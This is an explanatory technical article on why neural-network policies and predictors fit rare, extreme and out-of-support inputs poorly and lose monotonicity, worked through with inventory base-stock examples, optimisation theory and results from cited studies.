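# Why neural network policies lose monotonicity and fit poorly on rare and extreme inputs

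## What is a monotone policy, and where does its training data run out?

A policy is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. A thermostat follows one when it switches the heating on below 19 degrees, and a shop follows one when it uses its stock and recent sales to decide how many units to reorder. When the state consists of many numbers, engineers often use a neural network to compute the action, and they adjust the network on examples until its actions work well. The network can then be excellent in situations that are common in the training data and badly wrong in situations that are rare or missing. One easily recognised failure is an output that starts to rise as an input grows when it should only fall, so that a fuller warehouse leads to a larger order. Networks that make predictions, such as weather forecasts, can also go wrong on rare and extreme inputs, because engineers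 fit them in much the same way.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation function is max(0, z), where z is the sum, so negative sums become zero and positive sums stay unchanged. The output of such a network is piecewise linear in its input, which means its graph is made of flat pieces joined at creases.

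Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained networks of modest size as inventory policies in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a study from Amazon. The simplest network takes 37 numbers about a product (demand in each of the last 32 periods, four prices and costs, and the stock on hand) and outputs the quantity to order.

Training requires a score, called the loss, which for prediction is usually the average squared error, L = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − a_i)². Here f(x_i) is the network's output for example i, a_i is the correct answer, and n is the number of examples. Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. At each step it computes the derivative ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which measures how L would change if w moved slightly, and then replaces w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the step size. When outcomes are noisy, the function with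 the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the input.

Often, a policy's training data doesn't include correct outputs to copy. Maggiar and colleagues instead simulate a shop for 100 periods, add up the profit, and adjust the weights to increase it. With or without correct outputs, training improves average performance over the inputs that occur in training, and that average can be very good even when the outputs for a few inputs are very bad.

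### When an output should move only one way

A function is monotone in one of its inputs if it never changes direction as that input grows and the others stay fixed. A function f is non-increasing in the input x_j when ∂f/∂x_j ≤ 0 everywhere, and non-decreasing when ∂f/∂x_j ≥ 0 everywhere. It can be flat in places, but a single region where the slope has the wrong sign breaks monotonicity. At a kink, where the derivative is undefined, we instead compare the values of f at pairs of inputs that differ only in x_j.

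The monotonicity condition should apply only when the other features stay fixed. *DIM* (2025), which describes a training method that penalises violations of monotonicity, states the condition for any two observations, so that if feature j is larger in one of them, the prediction should be at least as large too. Taken literally, this is too strong. The inventory version would forbid a larger order for a product with 50 units in stock and weekly sales of 500 than for one with 10 units in stock and weekly sales of 5.

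The standard example of a monotone policy is the base-stock rule,

q(y) = max(S − y, 0),

where y is the stock on hand, S is a fixed target level and q is the order. With S = 120, a shop that holds 40 units orders 80, and a shop that holds 120 or more orders nothing. The slope is −1 below S and 0 above it, so more stock on hand never justifies a larger order. The rule is optimal when orders arrive at once, placing an order has no fixed cost, and demand in each period is independent and follows the same distribution. S then depends on two costs. Write c_u for the loss on each unit the shop is short of (the margin, plus any penalty for a disappointed customer) and c_o for the cost of each unit left over. S is the level that demand stays at or below with probability c_u/(c_u + c_o). If a missing unit costs 9 and a surplus unit costs 1, S is the 90th percentile of demand.

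If orders take time to arrive and the shop loses sales when it runs out of stock, the base-stock rule is no longer optimal and the best policy has no simple formula. But inventory theorists have proved, as Maggiar and colleagues recount, that the best order still never rises when the stock on hand or in transit increases.

That proof is why a rising order is a mistake here. Elsewhere the reason may be domain knowledge, which DIM's users rely on to pick the features to constrain. Without a proof or domain knowledge, a non-monotone output is not in itself an error. For example, suppose a shop knows only its last four periods of demand. It fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to their mean and spread, as one benchmark rule in the Amazon study does with a longer history, and sets the target S at the 90th percentile. If demand was 100 in three of the periods, S is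 about 133 when the fourth demand is 0, about 103 when it is 90, and about 183 when it is 200. The target should fall and then rise like this, because a fourth demand of 90 suggests steady demand, while 0 or 200 suggests volatile demand. Forcing the order to rise with every past demand would make this policy worse.

### Rare, extreme and outside

The training distribution describes how likely different inputs are to appear during training, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce. For example, a warehouse might have room for 1,000 units but usually hold between 20 and 120 units of one product.

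- A stock of 110 just after a surge in sales may be rare although neither number is unusual by itself. The combination lies in a sparse region, a part of the support where training inputs are few.
- A stock of 900, after a customer cancels a bulk purchase, is an extreme input: its value is far from typical. It still lies inside the support, and the records will contain it now and then.
- A stock of 5,000 cannot occur in that warehouse. It lies outside the support, and the policy meets it only if somebody moves the policy to a bigger building. Prediction for such inputs is extrapolation.

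Inside the support of the training distribution, the expected loss defines a correct output for every input. It adds up the errors in all regions, each weighted by its probability, and the function that minimises it equals the conditional mean in both sparse and crowded regions. With unlimited data and complete training, a flexible enough network would fit rare and extreme inputs correctly. In practice, networks fit them poorly because the regions' probabilities are so unequal. If a region holds one input in 1,000, an average squared error of 100 there adds only 0.1 to the loss, and removing it reduces the loss about as much as removing an average squared error of 0.1 everywhere else. Errors on rare and extreme inputs inside the support are therefore failures of fitting, which occur because the examples are few and the errors on them add little to the loss.

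Inputs outside the support of the training distribution have zero weight in the expected loss. Two functions that agree on the support therefore have the same expected loss even if they differ elsewhere, and neither longer training nor more data from the same distribution can distinguish them. Outside the support, the output depends on the assumptions built into the network's architecture and training. A ReLU network, for instance, tends to continue in a straight line. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, make the general point that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs an added assumption.

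One such assumption in their review, from Pfister and Bühlmann, is that the derivatives of the conditional mean stay within the same bounds outside the support as inside it. In the simplest version, if the slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value within the support, the value 3 units beyond the edge differs from the value at the edge by at most 6. Monotonicity is a similar assumption. If the policy orders nothing at a stock of 1,000, and orders cannot increase with stock or be negative, it must also order nothing at 5,000.

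The boundary is less clear for extreme inputs than in the warehouse example. A bell curve's support is the whole number line, so no input lies outside it, but every finite sample has a largest value. Engelke and colleagues therefore also describe a view of extrapolation that is common in extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. In this view, extrapolation is relative to the available data and can begin inside the support, where the sample thins out or ends. The definition by support separates the causes better, but a network relies on its assumptions about as much for an input above the largest training value as for one outside the support.

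### The quarrel over the word "extrapolation"

Papers define extrapolation differently, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, define it by the support, and note that this does not fully match the definition in Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. The 2021 paper uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For a single input, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. For two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

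Neither definition implies the other. If the training points form a ring, the middle of the ring is inside the hull but outside the support. A new draw from the training distribution is inside the support by definition, but it can easily fall outside the hull, and nearly always does when there are many input variables.

A point lies outside the hull exactly when it reaches further than every training point in some direction. Let each input have d independent coordinates, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and measure along the direction of the new point x. The product x·x is close to d. For a training point x_i, the product x·x_i scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about √d, and the largest of N such products is about √(2d ln N). The new point therefore reaches further than all the others unless N exceeds roughly e^(d/2), which for 100 coordinates is more than 10²¹ training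 points. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi that gives a similar exponential requirement for points spread evenly through a ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that, with high-dimensional data, even generalising to new draws from the same distribution requires extrapolating outside the hull.

Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 dimensions of a pretrained image network's internal representation and measured what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They concluded that deployed models extrapolate nearly all the time and still perform very well, so extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of poor performance.

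Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. Bonnasse-Gahot took networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and compressed the 128 activities in the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and rebuilds it. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in those coordinates. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

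Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of coordinates. If a straight segment is bent into an arc, the points between its ends no longer lie on the line joining them, although only the description of the data has changed. Such bending can change whether a point lies in the hull, but not whether it lies in the support. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), both accounts are probably right, which seems fair. But a test that flags nearly every input is not much help in locating where a policy goes wrong, as *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) points out from practice. With few input variables, the hull is still a handy check on the range of the data. However, *Everything all at once* (2025), which computes a seven-dimensional hull for environmental exposures, cautions that regions inside it may hold little or no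 data.

### A policy makes its own training data

So far we have assumed a fixed training distribution. Supervised learning has one, because the inputs in its dataset stay the same however the network changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, starts without such a dataset. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, all the states the policy learns from come from interaction with the environment. Those states depend on the policy's own actions.

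*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses d_π for the distribution of states that results from running a policy π. The aim is to find the π with the lowest expected loss over states from d_π. Changing the policy therefore changes both its actions and the states over which its loss is averaged.

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, so its training data covers only the states the expert visited. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε on those states. If its own run contained the same states, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But one mistake can carry it into states the expert never visited, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Since there are T chances to make that first mistake, and up to T steps of further mistakes after it, the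 expected number of mistakes can be on the order of T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number could rise from 0.1 to as many as 10.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on states it reaches itself, but a good policy seldom reaches bad states. Suppose a shop follows the base-stock rule with S = 120 and starts at or below that level. Orders raise the stock to at most 120 and sales only lower it, so the stock never exceeds 120. The training data therefore stops including surplus states, where the right order is zero. Early in training, a poor policy that ordered too much would have produced many of these states, but they disappeared as the policy improved.

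Surplus states can still occur under a good policy. If demand halves and the right target falls to 60, a shop with 110 units on the shelf is overstocked, and its policy must order correctly in a state missing from recent training. Designers can counter this by starting simulated runs from varied states. In the example without delivery delays, Maggiar and colleagues drew the initial stock at random between zero and twice the latest demand. Even with random starts in training, the states in the test run they plotted for a policy with delivery delays clustered in a small part of the state space, and training had given the network little reason to order sensibly outside that part.

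## Why do networks fit rare and extreme inputs worse than common ones?

A network can fit a rare or extreme input badly for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The training set may contain too few examples of it. Gradient descent may fit it so slowly that training ends first. Very large inputs may make the training steps unstable, which worsens the fit on all inputs. Finally, the payoff in that state may depend so little on the action that a wrong action barely lowers it, so training does little to correct the action.

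Longer training removes errors caused by slow fitting. It also removes errors where the payoff is nearly flat, as long as some slope remains, but this may take far too long. It can't make up for missing examples, and it doesn't fix instability unless the step size is also reduced.

### Too few examples

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 falls in some region, and the training set has 5,000 examples. The region then contains five examples on average, and about 1 in 150 such training sets has none. If outcomes scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 30 units, the average of five outcomes typically misses the true mean by about 30/√5 ≈ 13 units. Reducing that error to 1 unit would take 900 examples from the region, or about 900,000 in total.

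When a region has only five noisy training outcomes, a network can predict better than those five alone would allow, because it uses the same weights for many inputs and so also learns from neighbouring regions. Longer training may undo this benefit, because a flexible network can eventually fit all five outcomes exactly, including their noise. Even a perfectly fitted network predicts the average outcome, so its prediction can fall short of an extreme one.

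Rare inputs need not be large. In many dimensions, even the most central input can be missing from the training data. *The DNNLikelihood* (Coccaro, Pierini and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to reproduce the likelihood function of a simulated particle-physics search, which measures how well each setting of 95 parameters explains the data. Random sampling hardly ever reaches the region around the function's peak, because that region holds so little probability. Similarly, a bell curve in 95 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but a typical sample lies about √95 ≈ 9.7 standard deviations away, and fewer than one sample in a trillion lies within 5.

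### Slow fitting

Now suppose examples are plentiful. Take two separate input cells, a common one with probability 0.999 and a rare one with probability 0.001. Each cell has its own weight θ, which is the network's output throughout the cell, and its own correct answer y. The loss is

L = ½ Σ p(θ − y)²,

where p is a cell's probability and the sum runs over both cells. The derivative with respect to a cell's weight is p(θ − y), so each step of gradient descent multiplies that cell's error by 1 − ηp, where η is the step size. At η = 1, the common cell's factor is 0.001, and a single step removes 99.9% of its error. The rare cell's factor is 0.999. Its error takes ln 2 / (−ln 0.999) ≈ 693 steps to halve, and about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

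If both errors start at the same size, the first step also removes 99.9% of the loss. An engineer watching the average loss would think training had finished, even though the rare cell's output had barely changed.

A larger step size η hardly helps. If ηp exceeds 2, the factor 1 − ηp drops below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. The common cell therefore limits η to about 2, and even at that step size the rare cell needs about 346 steps to halve its error. In general, the largest curvature of the loss limits the step size, and the smallest sets the slowest rate of progress. The curvature along a weight is the loss's second derivative, which is p here, so the ratio of largest to smallest, called the condition number, is 999. The number of steps that training needs grows roughly in proportion to this ratio.

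The delay remains even if each step uses one randomly drawn example instead of averaging over the whole dataset. With η = 1, the rare cell is then fitted as soon as one of its inputs is drawn. The probability that none has been drawn after t steps is 0.999^t, which again reaches one half after 693 steps.

Features in real data range from common to rare, so a network learns them gradually, starting with the most common. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) gives a theory in which the error on a feature shrinks as exp(−ft/τ), where f is the feature's frequency in the data, t is training time and τ is a constant. At time t, the network has learned features much more frequent than τ/t and has barely begun to learn much rarer ones. The loss falls more slowly when the frequencies tail off more slowly.

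### How density and detail set the speed

Treating inputs as separate cells ignores the fact that a real network's weights affect many inputs at once. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) derives the speed of learning for a case with shared weights. Its main theorem relies on strong assumptions. The input is a point on a circle, and the density of training inputs is constant within each of several arcs. The network is extremely wide, with ReLU units and two layers of weights, and gradient descent adjusts only the first layer to reduce squared error.

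A network this wide follows the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of training. Write e for the list of errors at the n training points. Each step changes it approximately to

e ← (I − ηH)e,

where I is the identity matrix and H is an n × n matrix that hardly changes during training. The entry H_ij measures how strongly a correction at point j also moves the output at point i. Some patterns of error keep their shape and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors of H, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. So λ now plays the part that p played for the separate cells.

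With many points on the circle, Basri and colleagues show that each pattern f satisfies

f″(x) = −(p(x)/(πλ)) f(x),

where p(x) is the density of training inputs at x. Where the density is constant, the solution is a wave whose frequency κ satisfies κ² = p/(πλ). Solving for the eigenvalue gives λ = p/(πκ²), and the time to learn the wave is proportional to 1/λ, so it grows as κ²/p. The theorem states that a target cos(κx) takes a number of steps of order κ²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density anywhere on the circle. A wave with three times the frequency, in a region with a tenth of the density, takes about 90 times as long to learn.

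Basri and colleagues tested how data density affects learning time by training a two-layer network on a circle with three arcs whose densities had the ratio 1:2:4. Learning times rose with the square of the frequency. The median times for the densest, middle and sparsest arcs had the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, very close to the 1:2:4 expected if learning time is inversely proportional to density. They conjectured that on a sphere the time would grow with the cube of the frequency divided by the density. But when two hemispheres differed in density by factors of 2, 3 and 4, their learning times differed by factors of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They suspect that their sampling of points on the sphere caused the shortfall, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

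Deeper networks seem to behave similarly. The patterns that Basri and colleagues computed for a network of depth 10 looked the same as those for two layers, although deep networks learn low frequencies with less delay. It is less certain that the theory extends to practice. Their convergence result for deep networks requires a width that grows at least as fast as the 30th power of the number of training points, and their timed experiments only tested density ratios up to 4. These results don't show that an ordinary network takes 1,000 times as long to learn a region that is 1,000 times sparser.

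This result also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. Engineers often stop early so that the network learns the smooth signal but not the noise, which varies quickly from point to point. But if one region is 100 times denser than another, the network learns noise of up to 10 times the signal's frequency in the dense region before it learns the signal in the sparse one, so no single stopping time suits both. The problem is worst for sharp features, which contain high frequencies. For example, a base-stock rule has a corner where orders reach zero, and a network rounds it off for longest where data are sparse.

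### What happens with rare classes

Language provides a test at a much larger scale, because a few words make up a large part of any text and most words are rare. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data.

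Plain gradient descent on random batches made little or no progress on the rare groups. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still higher than before training. Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, reduced the loss in every group. The loss on held-out text followed the same pattern.

In the two-cell example, the rare cell's gradient is small because it contains the factor p. Adam helps by dividing the gradient by its size, which cancels p. Sign descent discards the gradient's size entirely and moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. With steps of 0.01, it removes an error of 1 from both cells in 100 steps. In experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, sign descent worked about as well as Adam.

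An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the stall comes from the presence of much more common classes, not from the small number of examples per class. Kunstner and colleagues kept the ten digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 classes with five images each by stamping small barcodes on copies of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, even though every step used the full training set. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, still with five per class, gradient descent reached negligible training error within 200 steps.

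Longer training fixes the poor fit on rare classes. On a linear model, gradient descent eventually reduced the loss for every class, although the rarest classes took more than 1,000 steps to get back below their starting loss. Kunstner and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified problem where every class has its own input, gradient descent reduces the loss on a class with frequency π_k in proportion to 1/(π_k t), where t is training time. A class 1,000 times rarer therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the rate doesn't depend on π_k.

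Imbalance alone isn't enough to cause the stall. In a linear model, a step that corrects the output for input x_j changes the output for x_i in proportion to the product x_i·x_j. When 5,000 images in a class resemble one another, each benefits from the corrections for all the others and the class improves quickly, while images in a class of five benefit from only five corrections. If the samples are nearly orthogonal, these products are close to zero, so each sample benefits almost entirely from its own correction and common classes lose their advantage. Kunstner and colleagues confirmed this using random inputs with more dimensions than there were samples. Gradient descent was slow on rare classes when every coordinate had mean 1, but not when the mean was 0.

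A policy with a few dozen inputs is unlikely to benefit from this exception, because it can have only a few dozen mutually orthogonal input vectors and its training states tend to resemble one another. But these experiments vary how often each correct answer appears, whereas a policy's trouble starts with rare inputs. Rare answers and rare inputs coincide in the simplified proof, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that rare input tokens could cause similar delays, but they didn't test this.

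In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) removed the parts of a small language model one by one, until only a list of adjustable scores remained, which had to reproduce the tokens' frequencies. The gap between gradient descent and sign descent persisted after each removal. The gradient for a token's score is its predicted probability minus its true probability. If 10,000 tokens have frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the model initially predicts them all with equal probability, this gradient is about 1,100 times larger for the most common token than for the rarest. Yadav and colleagues proved that gradient descent needs many more steps than sign descent as the vocabulary grows, even when it computes every gradient exactly.

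The proof doesn't cover Adam itself. Sreckovic and colleagues found that carefully tuned gradient descent on small batches performs about as well as Adam, so plain gradient descent doesn't necessarily fail at every setting, although its steps remain unequal.

Adam also leaves some of the gap in place. It rescales individual weights, but a rare pattern can depend on a combination of many weights. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the size of updates across such combinations. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a network was trained on facts that appeared with very unequal frequencies. With Adam, the gap between common and rare facts persisted, while with Muon the network had nearly mastered the rare facts after 5,000 steps. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a related study by Vasudeva and colleagues, in which an idealised version of Muon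 did better on minority groups early in training. This early advantage is consistent with Muon mainly correcting slow fitting.

### Very large inputs

Gradients are too small for rare inputs and too large for inputs of large magnitude. Suppose a network with a single weight θ predicts a target y as θx. The loss on one example, ½(θx − y)², has curvature x², so the curvature for a batch is the average of x². Suppose also that |x| is 1 for almost all inputs and 100 for one in 1,000.

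An ordinary batch of 100 examples has curvature 1, and training on it is stable for step sizes below 2. If one of the 100 inputs is extreme, the curvature rises to (99 + 10,000)/100 ≈ 101, and the step-size limit falls to about 0.02. When 0.1% of inputs are extreme, about 9.5% of batches (1 − 0.999^100) contain at least one.

At a step size of η = 0.5, an ordinary batch halves the error in θ, but a batch with one extreme input multiplies it by about −49.5. Six ordinary batches in a row can undo this increase, but there is about a 45% chance that another extreme input arrives within the next six batches. Noise in the outcomes always leaves some error for the next extreme input to magnify, so training longer at this step size doesn't make θ settle. A step size of 0.01 avoids the problem, but each ordinary batch then removes only 1% of the error.

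In a larger network, different inputs act partly on different weights, so slow fitting and instability make each other worse. If each kind of input has its own weight, the curvature along that weight is pr², where p is the input's probability and r is its size. The table shows three kinds of input together. The largest curvature is 10, so gradient descent on the full dataset is stable only for step sizes below 0.2. The last column uses a step size of 0.1.

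| Kind of input | Probability p | Size r | Curvature pr² | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.998 | 1 | 0.998 | about 7 |
| Rare, ordinary size | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | about 6,900 |
| Rare and extreme | 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Rare inputs lower the smallest curvature and large inputs raise the largest, so both increase the condition number, which is 10,000 here. The rare input of ordinary size takes ten times as long to fit as in the two-cell example, although nothing about it has changed. With batches of 100, the step size would have to be even smaller, and at η = 0.01, halving this input's error would take about 69,000 steps.

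In this example the extreme input is the easiest to fit, but it makes the other inputs harder to fit. Something similar can happen in trained networks. During training, the largest curvature often rises until it hovers around the stability limit 2/η, which researchers call the edge of stability. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 small photographs. They had moved 50 of the images far from the rest, along the line between the average car and the average truck. When training reached the edge of stability, they split the run in two, keeping the step size in one branch and halving it in the other.

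The branch that stayed at the edge reduced the loss on the far-out images faster and the loss on typical images more slowly. This trade-off depended on the far-out images sharing a direction. When Kwag and colleagues moved each image the same distance in its own random direction, the images' influence on the sharpest direction of the loss fell by a factor of ten, and the trade-off largely disappeared. This suggests that large inputs can dominate training when they point the same way and so reinforce one another, but have no such advantage when they are scattered.

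### Regression on heavy-tailed inputs

*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) tests networks on a simple task with extreme inputs. Each example has d independent inputs, and the outcome is the last input plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. A perfect network would copy the last input, ignore the others and have a mean squared error of 1.

The inputs follow a Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is close to a bell curve, and the largest of 5,000 draws is typically about 4. With 2 degrees of freedom, the largest is typically about 80, and with 1, it is typically several thousand.

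The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, with either ReLU or sigmoid activation functions. A sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1 and flattens out for large inputs. Hickling and Prangle trained each network with Adam on 5,000 examples and kept the version with the lowest error on 5,000 validation examples. They then measured its error on 5,000 test examples. The table gives the median test error over five repeats, with the worst repeat in brackets.

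| Inputs d | Degrees of freedom | Sigmoid network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1.01 (1.02) | 1.01 (1.04) |
| 5 | 2 | 1.74 (6.19) | 1.06 (1.08) |
| 5 | 1 | 1,570 (8,570,000) | 3.45 (1,930) |
| 10 | 30 | 1.02 (1.02) | 1.02 (1.05) |
| 10 | 2 | 2.04 (7.28) | 1.03 (1.05) |
| 10 | 1 | 4,130 (1,090,000) | 8.41 (49.6) |
| 50 | 30 | 1.01 (1.04) | 1.08 (1.09) |
| 50 | 2 | 3.09 (5.26) | 1.27 (12.3) |
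| 50 | 1 | 10,300 (1,730,000) | 55.8 (6,590) |
| 100 | 30 | 1.02 (1.07) | 1.15 (1.2) |
| 100 | 2 | 3.41 (4.33) | 1.60 (1.74) |
| 100 | 1 | 102,000 (194,000) | 336 (1,200) |

Sigmoid networks do badly partly because their output can't keep growing with the input. ReLU networks don't have this limit, and two units can copy an input exactly, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). But ReLU networks still fail with 1 degree of freedom, and do worse when there are many irrelevant inputs. A wrong weight of 0.01 on an irrelevant input produces an error of 30 when that input is 3,000.

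Hickling and Prangle attribute the poor fit to the extreme gradients that extreme inputs produce. This is plausible, and their use of Adam suggests that rescaling each weight's step isn't enough to fix the problem. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unstable training. The training and test sets are the same size, so in half of all repeats the largest test value of the relevant input exceeds every training value, and the network has to extrapolate. A few such inputs can also dominate the average error. Predicting zero for one test input of 3,000 adds 3,000²/5,000 = 1,800 to the mean squared error, even if every other prediction is perfect.

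A lack of information seems a less likely cause. Ordinary linear regression estimates a slope more precisely when some inputs are very large, so these 5,000 examples would determine the right answer very well if the network could fit only straight lines. Theory offers little further guidance because, according to *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026), no general large-sample theory existed for fitting models to features that are independently heavy-tailed, as they are in this experiment.

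Hickling and Prangle propose keeping extreme values out of the network altogether. Their application is the normalizing flow, a model that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. Some earlier flows produced heavy-tailed samples by feeding heavy-tailed random numbers into the network. Hickling and Prangle feed in bell-curve numbers instead, and stretch the network's output z in a final layer:

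R(z) = μ + σ(s/λ)[P(z)^(−λ) − 1].

Here s is the sign of z, and P(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is further from zero than z. The parameter λ sets how heavy the tail is, while μ and σ shift and scale the result. With μ = 0 and σ = λ = 1, the values 1, 2 and 4 become about 2.2, 21 and 15,800. Earlier layers therefore don't have to handle numbers in the thousands.

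On artificial data with 50 dimensions and 0.5 degrees of freedom, the new flow scored 3.68 on a measure of misfit (lower is better), against 5.22 and 7.49 for two flows with heavy-tailed inputs. With lighter tails, at 1 degree of freedom, the scores were 2.54 against 2.62 and 2.65, and on nearly bell-shaped data there was no difference. On daily stock returns, the new flow was only slightly better than the better of the other two. So it helps mainly when tails are very heavy. It also suits models that produce extreme values better than policies that receive them, because the size of a policy's inputs is set from outside, and its designer can only compress them before they reach the network.

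### Payoffs too flat to learn from

A policy can also visit a state often, with inputs of ordinary size, and still learn little there. Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, simulated households that each use a small network π to choose how much to save, given their wealth and current productivity. A household's utility from consuming c is −1/c, so one more unit of consumption is worth u′(c) = 1/c². The household replays remembered situations and changes its weights θ by

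α Σ [β(1 + r)u′(c_next) − u′(c_now)] ∂π/∂θ,

where α is the learning rate, β discounts the future and r is the interest rate. The bracket is the gain from saving one more unit now and spending it next period. If a household consumes ten times as much in both periods, both terms in the bracket become 100 times smaller, and so does the correction for a mistake of the same proportion. Kuriksha concludes that learning is slow at high consumption, and that rich households can therefore go on saving too much for a long time.

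These households train with Adam, which doesn't fully correct for the smaller gradients from rich situations. Adam scales the updates to each weight separately, so it would cancel the shrinkage if every gradient became 100 times smaller. But a household's training examples mix rich and poor situations, and Adam scales both by the same factor when they affect the same weight. The poor situations therefore still account for most of that weight's movement.

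Flat payoffs and rare states slow training in the same way. The curvature along a separate weight becomes pr²h, where h is the curvature of the payoff with respect to the action, so a payoff that is 100 times flatter delays learning as much as a state that is 100 times rarer. The simulations don't separate the two effects. Kuriksha also finds that each household's experiences cluster in one region of wealth, and that children of poor parents often don't know how to save once they become rich. These children are more likely than others to end up saving too much, and lack of experience could explain that as well as flat payoffs could.

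When the payoff is exactly flat in a state, training on that state can't correct the policy. For example, if the network's output is to save more than a household can afford, the simulation cuts the amount to the maximum. A small change in the weights then leaves the action unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The same thing happens in an inventory policy that outputs max(0, z), where z is the network's raw result. If z is −50 in a state where the right order is 30, the policy orders nothing and gets no correction from that state, however often it occurs. Only weight updates from other states can move z above zero.

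Errors barely affect the training objective where the payoff is nearly flat. They become serious when the payoff changes or when the simulation left something out. For example, if a simulated shop pays almost nothing for storage, an unnecessary order when it is overstocked costs it very little, and training hardly corrects the error. The same order can be a costly mistake once the real warehouse starts charging for space.

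## What does a network output beyond its training data?

The training loss does not measure error on inputs outside the region covered by the training data, so a network's output there depends on its architecture, the form of its inputs and how the optimiser adjusted its weights. Researchers have found that the output commonly either continues in a straight line or drifts towards a constant.

### Many functions fit the same data

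Suppose the training data contain no inputs above x = b, and a function f(x) fits them perfectly. Then f(x) + c·max(0, x − b) fits them equally well for every value of c, because the added term is zero up to b. At any given point beyond b, we can choose c to give the function any value. The data therefore don't identify the function that generated them.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

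x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

They also prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two such candidates using noisy data from the training range. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the candidates on that range, n the number of measurements and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two candidates, the probability of choosing correctly when it is the true one is at most

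Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, the limit is 60%, which is little better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 measurements it rises to 99%. If the candidates agree exactly on the training range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however much data we collect. The limit applies to cross-validation too, since the held-out data come from the same range.

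A few measurements just outside the range help far more. The sine and the polynomial differ by 0.095 at x = 4, so one measurement there is as useful for telling them apart as nearly 190 measurements at x = π.

Aguilar and colleagues then trained networks with five hidden layers of tanh units on exact values of sin x for x between −π and π, and tested them between π and 3π. One network received x as input, and another received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training range. On the test range, the first network's error rose to 155.9%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%. The error is the average error divided by the average size of the correct values, so a network that always output zero would score 100%.

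The second network succeeded because the pair repeats every 2π, so every test input coincides with a training input. But one of its inputs was also the correct answer. The experiment shows how much the form of the input matters, but not that a network can find the right form by itself.

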